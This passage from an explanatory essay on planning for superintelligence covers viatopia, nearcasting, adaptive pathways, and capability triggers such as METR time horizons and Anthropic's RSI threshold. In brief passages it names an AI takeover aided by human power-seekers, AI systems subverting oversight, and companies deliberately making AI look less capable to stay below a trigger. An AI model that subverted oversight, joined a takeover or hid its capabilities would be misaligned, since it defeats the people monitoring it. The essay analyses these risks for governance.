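The argument is weakest where it relies on early rules lasting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the Outer Space Treaty has survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. But for most of that time, few countries could have made money by breaking it. A country with superintelligence might gain much more by breaking early rules, so they will last only if other countries are still strong enough to enforce them.

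### What can wait in three cases

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't divide up each problem as the table does, but their test suggests a division.

| Problem | What can wait | What can't |
|---|---|---|
| Space | How to share out other star systems, or whether to | Rules on who may send missions there, and on who owns resources nearer home |
| Digital minds | A full set of political rights | Research, minimum standards, and how companies train AIs to describe themselves |
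| Concentration of power | The best form of government in the long run | Limits on any group's control of AI, the army and the state |

Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that built the first large industry in space could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. Settling other galaxies might also take surprisingly little energy. Sending a one-kilogram probe towards each of the 10 billion galaxies within reach, at 99 percent of the speed of light, would take between several seconds and a minute of the Sun's output. If settlers can easily defend a star system, whoever arrives first may keep it.

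We can decide later who should own those galaxies, but we have to stop a first mover from deciding for everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest allowing missions beyond the solar system only with broad international consent. For resources within the solar system, they suggest limits that apply only once the space economy reaches, for example, 1 percent of the size of Earth's. They expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, which would leave very little time to influence them.

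**Digital minds** are AI systems that may have experiences or interests of their own. Companies have reasons both to make AI companions seem to have feelings and to train AIs to deny having any. If AIs do have interests, their owners could still profit by ignoring them, much as farmers have profited by breeding chickens to grow about four times faster than in the 1950s.

Minimum standards could require that such an AI be able to express its interests, refuse a task for good reason and ask to leave its situation. Voting rights are harder, because giving each copy a vote would give most power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. Rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving AIs more legitimate power, or less likely by giving them less reason to rebel. Because we don't know which effect would be stronger, early research on AI rights is more valuable than an early bill of rights.

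Very little of the work to prevent a concentration of power can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a human power grab to become possible before an AI takeover, because AIs could seize power more easily with help from people who already had some. Some of the people who could prevent a power grab will also lose influence early. AI researchers can restrain reckless companies by refusing to work for them, but only while those companies need them. At Anthropic, AI already does a growing share of the research.

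### Viatopia

Preventing a few irreversible mistakes still leaves open what a plan should aim for. MacAskill proposes "viatopia", an intermediate state from which a society can steer towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. Arel had already used the word in *Viatopia and Buy-In* (2025). Forethought's essay compares aiming for viatopia to climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness, because people who don't know which way to go can see more from there.

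The forum version of the essay gives a formal definition. For MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". That outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If we give it a value of 1, and the only alternative has value b, the condition is:

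p + (1 − p) × b ≥ 0.5

Here p is the probability of the best feasible outcome, and b is the value of the alternative. If the alternative is extinction, valued at 0, p must be at least 50 percent. If the alternative is as bad as the best outcome is good (b = −1), p must be at least 75 percent. A society with a 50 percent chance of extinction could therefore qualify as a viatopia, which is hard to reconcile with the "very low levels of catastrophic risk" on MacAskill's list of what a viatopia might contain.

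Nobody can measure these values, so the list is more useful to a planner than the formula. It adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which people want whatever their other goals. For a whole society, MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a low risk of catastrophe.

The society must also be able to choose its direction well. Provisionally, this means it would keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, help better arguments win over time, make decisions in ways that help people get what they value, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

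#### Between utopia and fixing one thing at a time

Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it. MacAskill objects that past utopias often look terrible to later generations, and ours probably would too. Someone confident in one moral theory might give it to a superintelligence and put the AI in charge, which would make any mistake in the theory very hard to correct.

The opposite approach is to fix the most urgent problems one by one. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the writer Kevin Kelly calls a similar idea protopianism. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argued that protopianism gives too little guidance on priorities. Faster AI might cure diseases sooner but also increase the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and protopianism has no method for comparing the two.

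This is somewhat unfair to protopians. As the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out, an AI that might soon kill everyone is also an urgent problem. A careful protopian could rank problems by probability and harm. The approaches differ more over choices that hurt nobody today but close off options later, such as a rule that whoever reaches an asteroid first owns it.

#### The long reflection

Viatopia grew partly out of the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and Toby Ord. In it, humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what a good future would be before trying to build it. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia. It might not need to be long, because superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly.

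Another candidate is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, people can leave any community, and no community can impose its ideal on the rest. It requires much less agreement than a long reflection, but someone still has to protect the right to leave.

### Two other ways to plan without a destination

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed a narrower approach called nearcasting, which means working out what people should do if transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. His example is a fictional company, Magma, that expects to build such AI within about a year. Magma trains its models on human feedback and can delay using a new one by 6 to 24 months without a rival deploying something similar but less safe. Karnofsky asks how Magma could make its AI safer, and then what it should do with AI it trusts.

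A nearcast is specific enough to produce a list of tasks. It also focuses on the futures that leave the least time to prepare, and people can repeat it every year to see how their conclusions change. But its assumptions go out of date. In early 2026 the leading company was probably no more than two months ahead, so a real company in Magma's position could safely delay for six months only if its rivals were cautious too.

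Karnofsky also thought the transition would probably be less sudden than in the example. One reader objected to the name "nearcast" because nearcasts lack the track record that election "nowcasts" have.

In a later interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky listed 39 projects people could start on and said that AI safety now had plenty of concrete work with clear goals. Nearcasting suits this work, but it is much less useful for deciding what kind of society should follow the transition, because by then the world would no longer resemble today's.

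#### Transition management

Transition management keeps a long-term vision but expects to change it. Dutch researchers developed the method around 2000 to make energy, farming and other systems more sustainable. Loorbach and Rotmans (2006), in *Managing transitions for sustainable development*, argue that governments can't control such changes but can influence their speed and direction. The method has four main steps, which people repeat:

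1. Bring together a small network of innovators, called a transition arena.
2. Agree on a long-term vision and some possible paths towards it.
3. Try out parts of those paths in experiments.
4. Use the results to revise the vision, the paths and the membership of the network.

The planners judge each policy both by its immediate results and by how much it helps the wider transition. This lets them fund an experiment that achieves little at first but teaches them something important.

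Loorbach and Rotmans use Dutch water management to show how such a transition unfolds. From the 1960s, protests over a planned storm barrier drew attention to the ecological damage that large flood defences could do. In 1987 six civil servants won a national competition with a plan that gave nature more room, and a national policy document took up similar ideas two years later. Local water boards resisted, but floods in the 1990s put water back on the political agenda. By 2004 the new approach had broad support.

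This shows that a country can change direction without a finished blueprint, but it doesn't test transition management, because most of it happened before the method existed. *Explorative Transition Governance* (2026), a review of the field, acknowledges that how much an intervention contributes to a long-term transition is extremely difficult to tell. The notes to *Designing long-term policy*, a critical review of the Dutch experience, warn that a method this general can be abused, and that planners may struggle to stay on course while adapting.

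For AI, the timescale is a bigger problem. The Dutch water transition took about forty years and was still incomplete. Governments can experiment now with ways to share income from AI, for example, but they may not get a second try if they give a superintelligence control of an army.

### Can a waypoint help choose between two policies?

Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia was vacuous. MacAskill accepted that it was mainly a way to organise thinking, but argued that it still leads to different recommendations.

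The 80,000 Hours interview contains a good test. If governments are going to build superintelligence, MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to the United States acting alone, because any one democracy might become authoritarian. Suppose each of five countries has a 20 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

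The real risks wouldn't be independent. If the five countries shared one AI system, and there were a 5 percent chance that somebody could use it to take over all of them, the total risk would be at least 5 percent. That is still well below 20 percent, so the coalition is safer on these invented figures.

But MacAskill is "agnostic and confused" about whether such a coalition would be better than private companies under government regulation. The list of good conditions doesn't settle this, because its items can conflict. Dividing power keeps more futures open but may also let more people build dangerous weapons, so some people who worry about catastrophe want very few actors in charge. David Mathers, a reader, noticed that the original essay didn't mention concentration of power. In the later interview, MacAskill clearly favoured distributing power.

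People who agree on the waypoint can also disagree about the facts. Tristan Katz, another reader, argued that delaying superintelligence should come first, and that a positive vision might mislead people about the danger. MacAskill supports slowing or pausing once AI reaches roughly human level and automates AI research, but opposes an immediate pause on training new models. He thinks that during such a pause, less careful companies would catch up and everyone would stockpile chips for a faster race later. Someone who expected governments to control the chips could aim for the same viatopia and support a pause now.

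Aiming for viatopia therefore rules out some policies, such as giving one person permanent control, but planners need forecasts and priorities to choose between many of the others. Mathers also asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. They are probably better at naming its ingredients, since few people want war or poverty, but they may be no better at deciding how much freedom to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe.

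### Would well-regulated markets be enough?

A reader called Simon argued that markets might already be the best route to a good future. Governments would prevent monopolies, including a monopoly on superintelligence, and tax activities that harm others. Nobody would have to design the final society, because it would emerge from people's choices.

Ord replied, in the discussion under MacAskill's essay, that economic theory supports a weaker claim than this. Under ideal conditions, a market reaches a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. This can be true even if one person owns everything and eight billion have nothing, because helping the eight billion would mean taking something from the owner. A market can reach a fairer result if the government first redistributes wealth, but then the fairness may come mostly from the redistribution.

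Simon agreed that redistribution was essential, and suggested that existing taxes and welfare systems might grow with the economy. This is a sensible place to start because countries already know how to run these systems. But the proposal depends on governments that can tax and break up the most powerful AI companies, and gradual disempowerment could make governments less able or less willing to do either. Digital minds that own nothing would also have no influence in a market.

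### Keeping options open without losing stability

A society that can easily change everything can also become a dictatorship. To keep its options open, it has to make a few things hard to change. MacAskill calls this "lock-out", and told 80,000 Hours that one example could be a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. The ban would itself be a major decision, but it would leave the larger decision about settling those systems to people who might know more.

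Enforcing the ban would be difficult. Because one successful launch could defeat it, somebody would need the power to stop every launch for more than seventy years, and they could misuse that power. AI might also make agreements too hard to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that countries could use AI to enforce a treaty forever, even if all of them came to regret it.

Giving the ban an expiry date keeps it from becoming a permanent mistake, but ambitious countries can then prepare for that date. Keeping the ban until every country agrees to lift it removes the date, but lets any one country keep the ban in place forever. Allowing a large majority, well short of unanimity, to lift the ban would be a compromise.

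### Who decides when to leave?

MacAskill doesn't say who would decide that a society was ready to move on. In the interview, he instead asks how widely to share power, whether AIs and future generations should have some of it, when to make the biggest decisions, and by what method. A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that "we" could have such a discussion, since people can't agree on much simpler things. The computer engineer Wei Dai made a related objection to letting better arguments win, which is that people disagree about which arguments are better.

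MacAskill's most promising answer is that people may not need to agree. Someone who mainly cares about preserving life on Earth could look after the solar system, while someone who wants as many happy lives as possible could settle distant stars. Both might get nearly everything they want. This works only if each has enough power to bargain, and it doesn't help when two groups want incompatible things for the same place.

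Another newsletter reader suggested never leaving viatopia, so that society would always stay open to improvement. That would make viatopia the destination, and society would still have to make some irreversible choices, such as whether to settle the stars. A society could let ordinary majorities make decisions that later majorities can reverse, and require much wider consent for irreversible ones, instead of setting one date for leaving.

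MacAskill compares the task to the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787, which agreed on procedures without deciding everything that would follow. The delegates also set two rules that enslaved people had no vote on. The first barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and couldn't be amended until then. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. The second gave every state an equal vote in the Senate with no expiry date, and a state still can't lose that vote without its own consent.

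## How can a plan be revised as the transition unfolds?

A plan for AI can name the observations that would change it. It can't rely on fixed dates, like the one the delegates of 1787 set for when Congress could reconsider the slave trade, because forecasts of the same AI milestone differ by years and change every few months. A signpost is something observable that shows which future is unfolding, such as the length of the software projects AI can complete. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which a prepared action starts. Water and flood planners, who also disagree about the climate of 2080, have used signposts and triggers for years.

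### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method now called robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners usually agree on a forecast and then look for the best plan to fit it. Robust decision making starts with a plan and asks what would make it fail:

1. Propose a plan, which may simply be the current one.
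2. Use a computer model to run it through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Find out what the futures in which it fails have in common.
4. Amend the plan to do better in those futures, then run it again.

Probabilities come in only at the end, when planners decide whether the failures are likely enough to be worth the cost of preventing them.

RAND researchers tried this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to an area east of Los Angeles. They ran the agency's long-term plan through several hundred futures. The plan did worst when the climate became drier, imported supplies shrank more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. The researchers then tested versions in which the agency tracked its surplus and invested in conservation and recycling if the surplus fell too low. These versions failed much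 less often.

For AI, an analyst could vary how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much computing power experiments need and how close the leading companies are to each other. Such a model could show when a ninety-day review of new AI systems becomes too slow. But the water model uses well-understood facts about rain and pipes, and nobody knows as much about how governments would behave once superintelligence exists.

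### A map of what can follow what

Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues proposed a related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, in 2013. Planners who use it assume that every action will stop working once conditions have changed enough. For example, a sea wall might keep a town dry until the sea has risen by 40 centimetres. Engineers can work out that limit, even though nobody knows in which year the sea will reach it.

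The planners find this limit, called a tipping point, for each action. They then draw the actions as a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and stations show where planners can switch to another line. A good first action keeps useful later actions available.

London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, used the same idea before Haasnoot and colleagues published their method. The Environment Agency expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres this century but also considered a rise of 2.7 metres. Higher river walls and an improved Thames Barrier would cope with the expected rise, but a much larger rise would require a new barrier. The agency therefore didn't have to settle on one sea level when it published the plan in 2012. It monitors ten indicators and reviews the plan regularly. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from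 2065 to 2050. It intends to decide by 2040 what London will need from 2070.

Even a simple signpost can mislead. In the winter of 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times, about as often as engineers think it can reliably close in a year. But 41 of those closures were due to rivers swollen by exceptional rain. Someone who looked only at the total might have ordered a new barrier decades too early.

A government could draw a similar map for AI. Suppose it wants people outside a company to learn about a dangerous ability in the company's AI before that AI does most of the work on its successor. The limits below are guesses.

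| Action | When it stops being enough | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | Companies use their most important models internally long before release | Evaluators inside the company |
| Evaluators inside the company | AI does research faster than the evaluators can check it | Limits on computing power for automated research |
| Limits on computing power | Better algorithms make small, hidden data centres dangerous | An international halt that also covers research on algorithms |

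The first action may already have reached its limit. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models account for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The later actions probably take longer to prepare, so a government would need to start preparing them while the earlier ones still seemed adequate.

#### How early should a trigger be?

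London's planners allow thirty years between deciding and needing the new defences, which is possible because the sea rises by millimetres a year. AI signposts move much faster. If a signpost doubles every D months, the next action takes L months to prepare, and the current action fails when the signpost reaches T, the trigger should be no higher than:

T / 2^(L/D)

Suppose evaluators inside companies are no longer enough once AI can complete month-long software projects, which take a person about 160 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time for task length at roughly four months, down from seven. At that rate, task length doubles three times in a year, so if the next action takes a year to prepare, preparation should start when AI can complete 20-hour tasks (160/8). If it takes two years, task length doubles six times, so preparation should start at 2.5-hour tasks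 (160/64). AI passed that level in 2025, so a government that needs two years should already be preparing.

The change in doubling time would also have left planners with less warning than they expected. Someone in early 2025 who assumed a seven-month doubling time and wanted two years' warning would have set the trigger at about 15 hours. At the faster pace, that trigger would give them about 14 months.

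The formula also treats every doubling as equally informative. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. A doubling time fitted partly to short tasks may therefore be a poor guide to long ones.

### When does it pay to act in stages?

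Suppose a government is considering strict controls on AI companies. It could impose them now, or wait until it sees serious harm. It could also act in stages, by hiring inspectors and passing standby powers now but using those powers only when a trigger fires. Analysts often compare such plans by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan for the future that actually happens:

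regret = best score in that future − this plan's score

The scores in this table are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

| Plan | AI stalls | Gradual progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret so far | Rapid but unobserved | Largest regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 (6) | 6 (1) | 7 (0) | 6 | 7 (0) | 6 |
| Wait | 10 (0) | 5 (2) | 0 (7) | 7 | 0 (7) | 7 |
| Act in stages | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | 5 (2) | 2 | 0 (7) | 7 |

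Across the first three futures, acting in stages is the safest choice because its maximum regret is only 2. In the fourth future, AI advances just as rapidly, but inside a company where no inspector can see it. The standby powers stay unused, and the staged plan does no better than waiting. When this future is included, acting now has the lowest maximum regret. A staged plan therefore works only if its signposts give warning while there is still time to act.

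Choosing by largest regret has an obvious flaw. It gives the unobserved future the same weight whether its probability is one in two or one in a million. Rough probabilities help here. Suppose stalled, gradual and rapid progress are equally likely, and let f be the chance that the signposts fail if progress is rapid. On average, the staged plan beats acting now by:

(4 + 1 − 2 − 5f) / 3 = (3 − 5f) / 3

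Acting in stages is better than acting now as long as f, the chance that the signposts fail, is below 60 percent. If rapid progress has a 50 percent chance and the other two scenarios have 25 percent each, f must be below 10 percent. If rapid progress has a 60 percent chance and the other two have 20 percent each, acting now is better even if the signposts never fail.

So people who expect rapid progress have more reason to act now, and they need much better signposts if they don't act now. The likelihood of a stall also matters, because acting in stages saves the most if progress stalls. Anthropic describes three futures much like those in the table and considers a stall unlikely. With no chance of a stall, these scores would favour the staged plan only if gradual progress were more than twice as likely as rapid progress.

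A government can also improve the staged plan, for example by placing inspectors inside companies. If that raised the plan's score in the unobserved future from 0 to 2, its largest regret would fall to 5, and it would again rank first.

### Have RAND's triggers been met?

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers, which are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI systems that substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. If either occurs, planners who assume a long timeline should revise their assumptions, though neither trigger starts a particular action.

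Sarma and colleagues also match the type of evidence to the type of policy. Security measures should respond to what an AI system can do, even before its release. Policies on jobs can respond to measured changes in wages and employment, but governments must build the unemployment insurance and retraining systems in advance because they take years to set up. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

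#### Projects lasting several weeks

METR's measure of task length is the closest available signpost. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it estimates how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes successfully half the time. It doesn't measure how long the AI can keep working. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score.

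*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would be able to complete two-week tasks around March 2027. On this measure, the trigger hasn't been met, but it is close.

Some individual projects arguably meet it already. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which would have taken people far longer. However, an engineer supervised the work, and the AI had the original program as an exact standard to match.

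Results on ordinary research are much weaker. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents at the company completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Naam's criticism of METR's chart relies on data like these. The RAND trigger doesn't specify what kind of project counts or how often the AI must succeed, so both sides can claim to be right.

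#### More than half of AI research

Estimates of how much of the work AI does also depend heavily on the measure. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, but people still chose which problems to work on. The company's broader measure of how much research AI does rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. If it kept rising by five points a month, it would pass 50 percent around January 2027, though growth so far may have been faster than that.

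Deciding what is worth trying may be the hardest part of research to automate. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI company could automate most of its programming and experiments and still depend on people for these decisions.

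#### A trigger that a company set for itself

Anthropic has tied some of its security and monitoring plans to how much AI speeds up its research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), describes the threshold as the point when AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

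In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. METR later estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), which cast doubt on Anthropic's view. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company had probably crossed its threshold.

Whether the threshold has been passed depends partly on what it counts. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, so AI alone would give a pace of about 1.8 times, slightly below two. The range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to settle the question. A better trigger would specify how sure people need to be. For example, Anthropic could commit to acting once an outside evaluator thinks there is at least a 20 percent chance that it has passed the threshold.

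### Can institutions keep up?

A trigger is of little use if the response takes longer than the warning it gives. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 60 percent in those 11 weeks. Even an ordinary METR measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and new laws take far longer.

Governments can shorten the delay by preparing the response in advance. A legislature could decide now what an emergency order may require, who can issue it and when it expires, so that officials only have to confirm that the trigger has been met. Monitoring would also have to be much more frequent. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) introduced updates between editions of the *International AI Safety Report* for this reason. Sarma and colleagues think monitoring may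 come to resemble quantitative finance, with analysts continuously updating many imperfect signals and looking for sudden changes as well as trends.

AI can do some of this work. Anthropic found that human code review had become a bottleneck, so it now also uses an automated reviewer. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused earlier incidents on the company's website.

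A capability trigger may also be based on the wrong measure. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the point at which AI progress becomes self-reinforcing. This point depends not only on how capable the AI is but also on how long companies take to put new research into use and how quickly good ideas run out, so two companies with equally capable AI could be on opposite sides of it. To see it coming, monitors would have to track how much each new model speeds up work on the next, as well as its test scores.

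Revising a plan in response to signposts doesn't help if AI advances faster than anyone can prepare. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. For those timelines, and for choices that can't be undone, a government has to act before the signposts are clear.

### Evidence that only the companies hold

Public signposts mostly measure public models, and a company may have used a stronger model internally for months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, and their evidence covers only public models.

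Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second concern is reasonable, since a monitoring system that spread the methods behind the acceleration could make the problem worse.

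But a trigger doesn't require publishing the methods. Evaluators with full access could announce whether it has fired, and how confident they are, while keeping the evidence private. A second team could check their work with the same access and confidentiality. The evaluators would need to see unreleased models, and the company shouldn't be able to veto the announcement.

Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may not want to be the first to report how much of its research AI does, because the figures could attract regulators or help competitors. A legal requirement to report them would solve that. OpenAI itself says AI companies should have to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement.

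### Gaming a trigger, or ignoring it

Once a measure has consequences, companies have reason to influence it. Sarma and colleagues note that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, one that differed substantially from the version it released. A company trying to stay below a trigger would instead make its AI look less useful. For example, if the trigger were AI doing half of research, the company could have an employee approve every step and then describe the work as human-led.

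Using several measures makes this harder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking how a company divides its research spending between staff and equipment, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert oversight. A company could fake one of these measures, but it would struggle to fake all of them consistently. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. A company with usage that high would find it hard to claim that AI played only a small part in its research.

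Governments may also do nothing when a trigger is met, and a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore. AI has passed professional exams and outgrown one test after another, yet Sarma and colleagues note that no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They still argue against "trip wires" that start a response automatically, because people can't specify the right threshold in advance or foresee what the response should be.

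Since 1991, American banking law has offered a partial answer by requiring regulators to take increasingly strict steps as a bank's capital falls, and usually to take over the bank within 90 days once its capital is nearly gone. This makes it hard for regulators to ignore a failing bank. But in the 2008 financial crisis, many banks still appeared well capitalised shortly before they failed, because the capital figures lagged behind the losses. Automatic rules can prevent delay once a signpost is reached, but the response will still be late if the signpost lags behind events.

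For AI, the choice could depend on how much harm a mistake would do. More frequent testing and tighter security would do little harm if they proved unnecessary, so they can start automatically. An unnecessary halt to AI development would do much more, so its trigger could instead require a public decision within, say, two weeks. Anthropic adds that for a pause to be credible, its terms must specify in advance what would lift it and who would judge whether those conditions had been met. That judgment shouldn't be left to the companies subject to the pause.

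### Futures that nobody tested

The regret table favoured the staged plan until somebody thought of a fourth future. Robust decision making can also miss futures that nobody thought of. A computer can run a plan through a million futures, but if its model assumes that companies always obey the law, none of those futures will include a company that breaks it.

Planners can pay people outside their team to look for ways the plan could fail. Sarma and colleagues recommend this for forecasting models, with critics constructing scenarios in which the predictions fail. The critics need access to the model's assumptions, and some should come from fields other than AI.

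Planners can also watch for evidence that their whole set of futures is wrong. For each signpost, they can write down the range they expect in each future and reopen the analysis if a reading falls outside all of them. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best AI would manage software tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered the forecast much too low. By November, the figure was about 40 hours, the top of the range.

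This check needs precise measurements, but the 12-hour estimate had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true value could have been well below the forecast range or far above it. METR has since added longer tasks, but AI keeps catching up with its tests, and the measurements are least reliable for the most capable systems.

A plan should keep some money, staff and legal authority in reserve for developments that nobody has forecast. This is hard to defend in a budget, because officials can't say what the reserve is for. They could at least specify who may release it, how quickly, and how soon afterward a legislature must approve its use.
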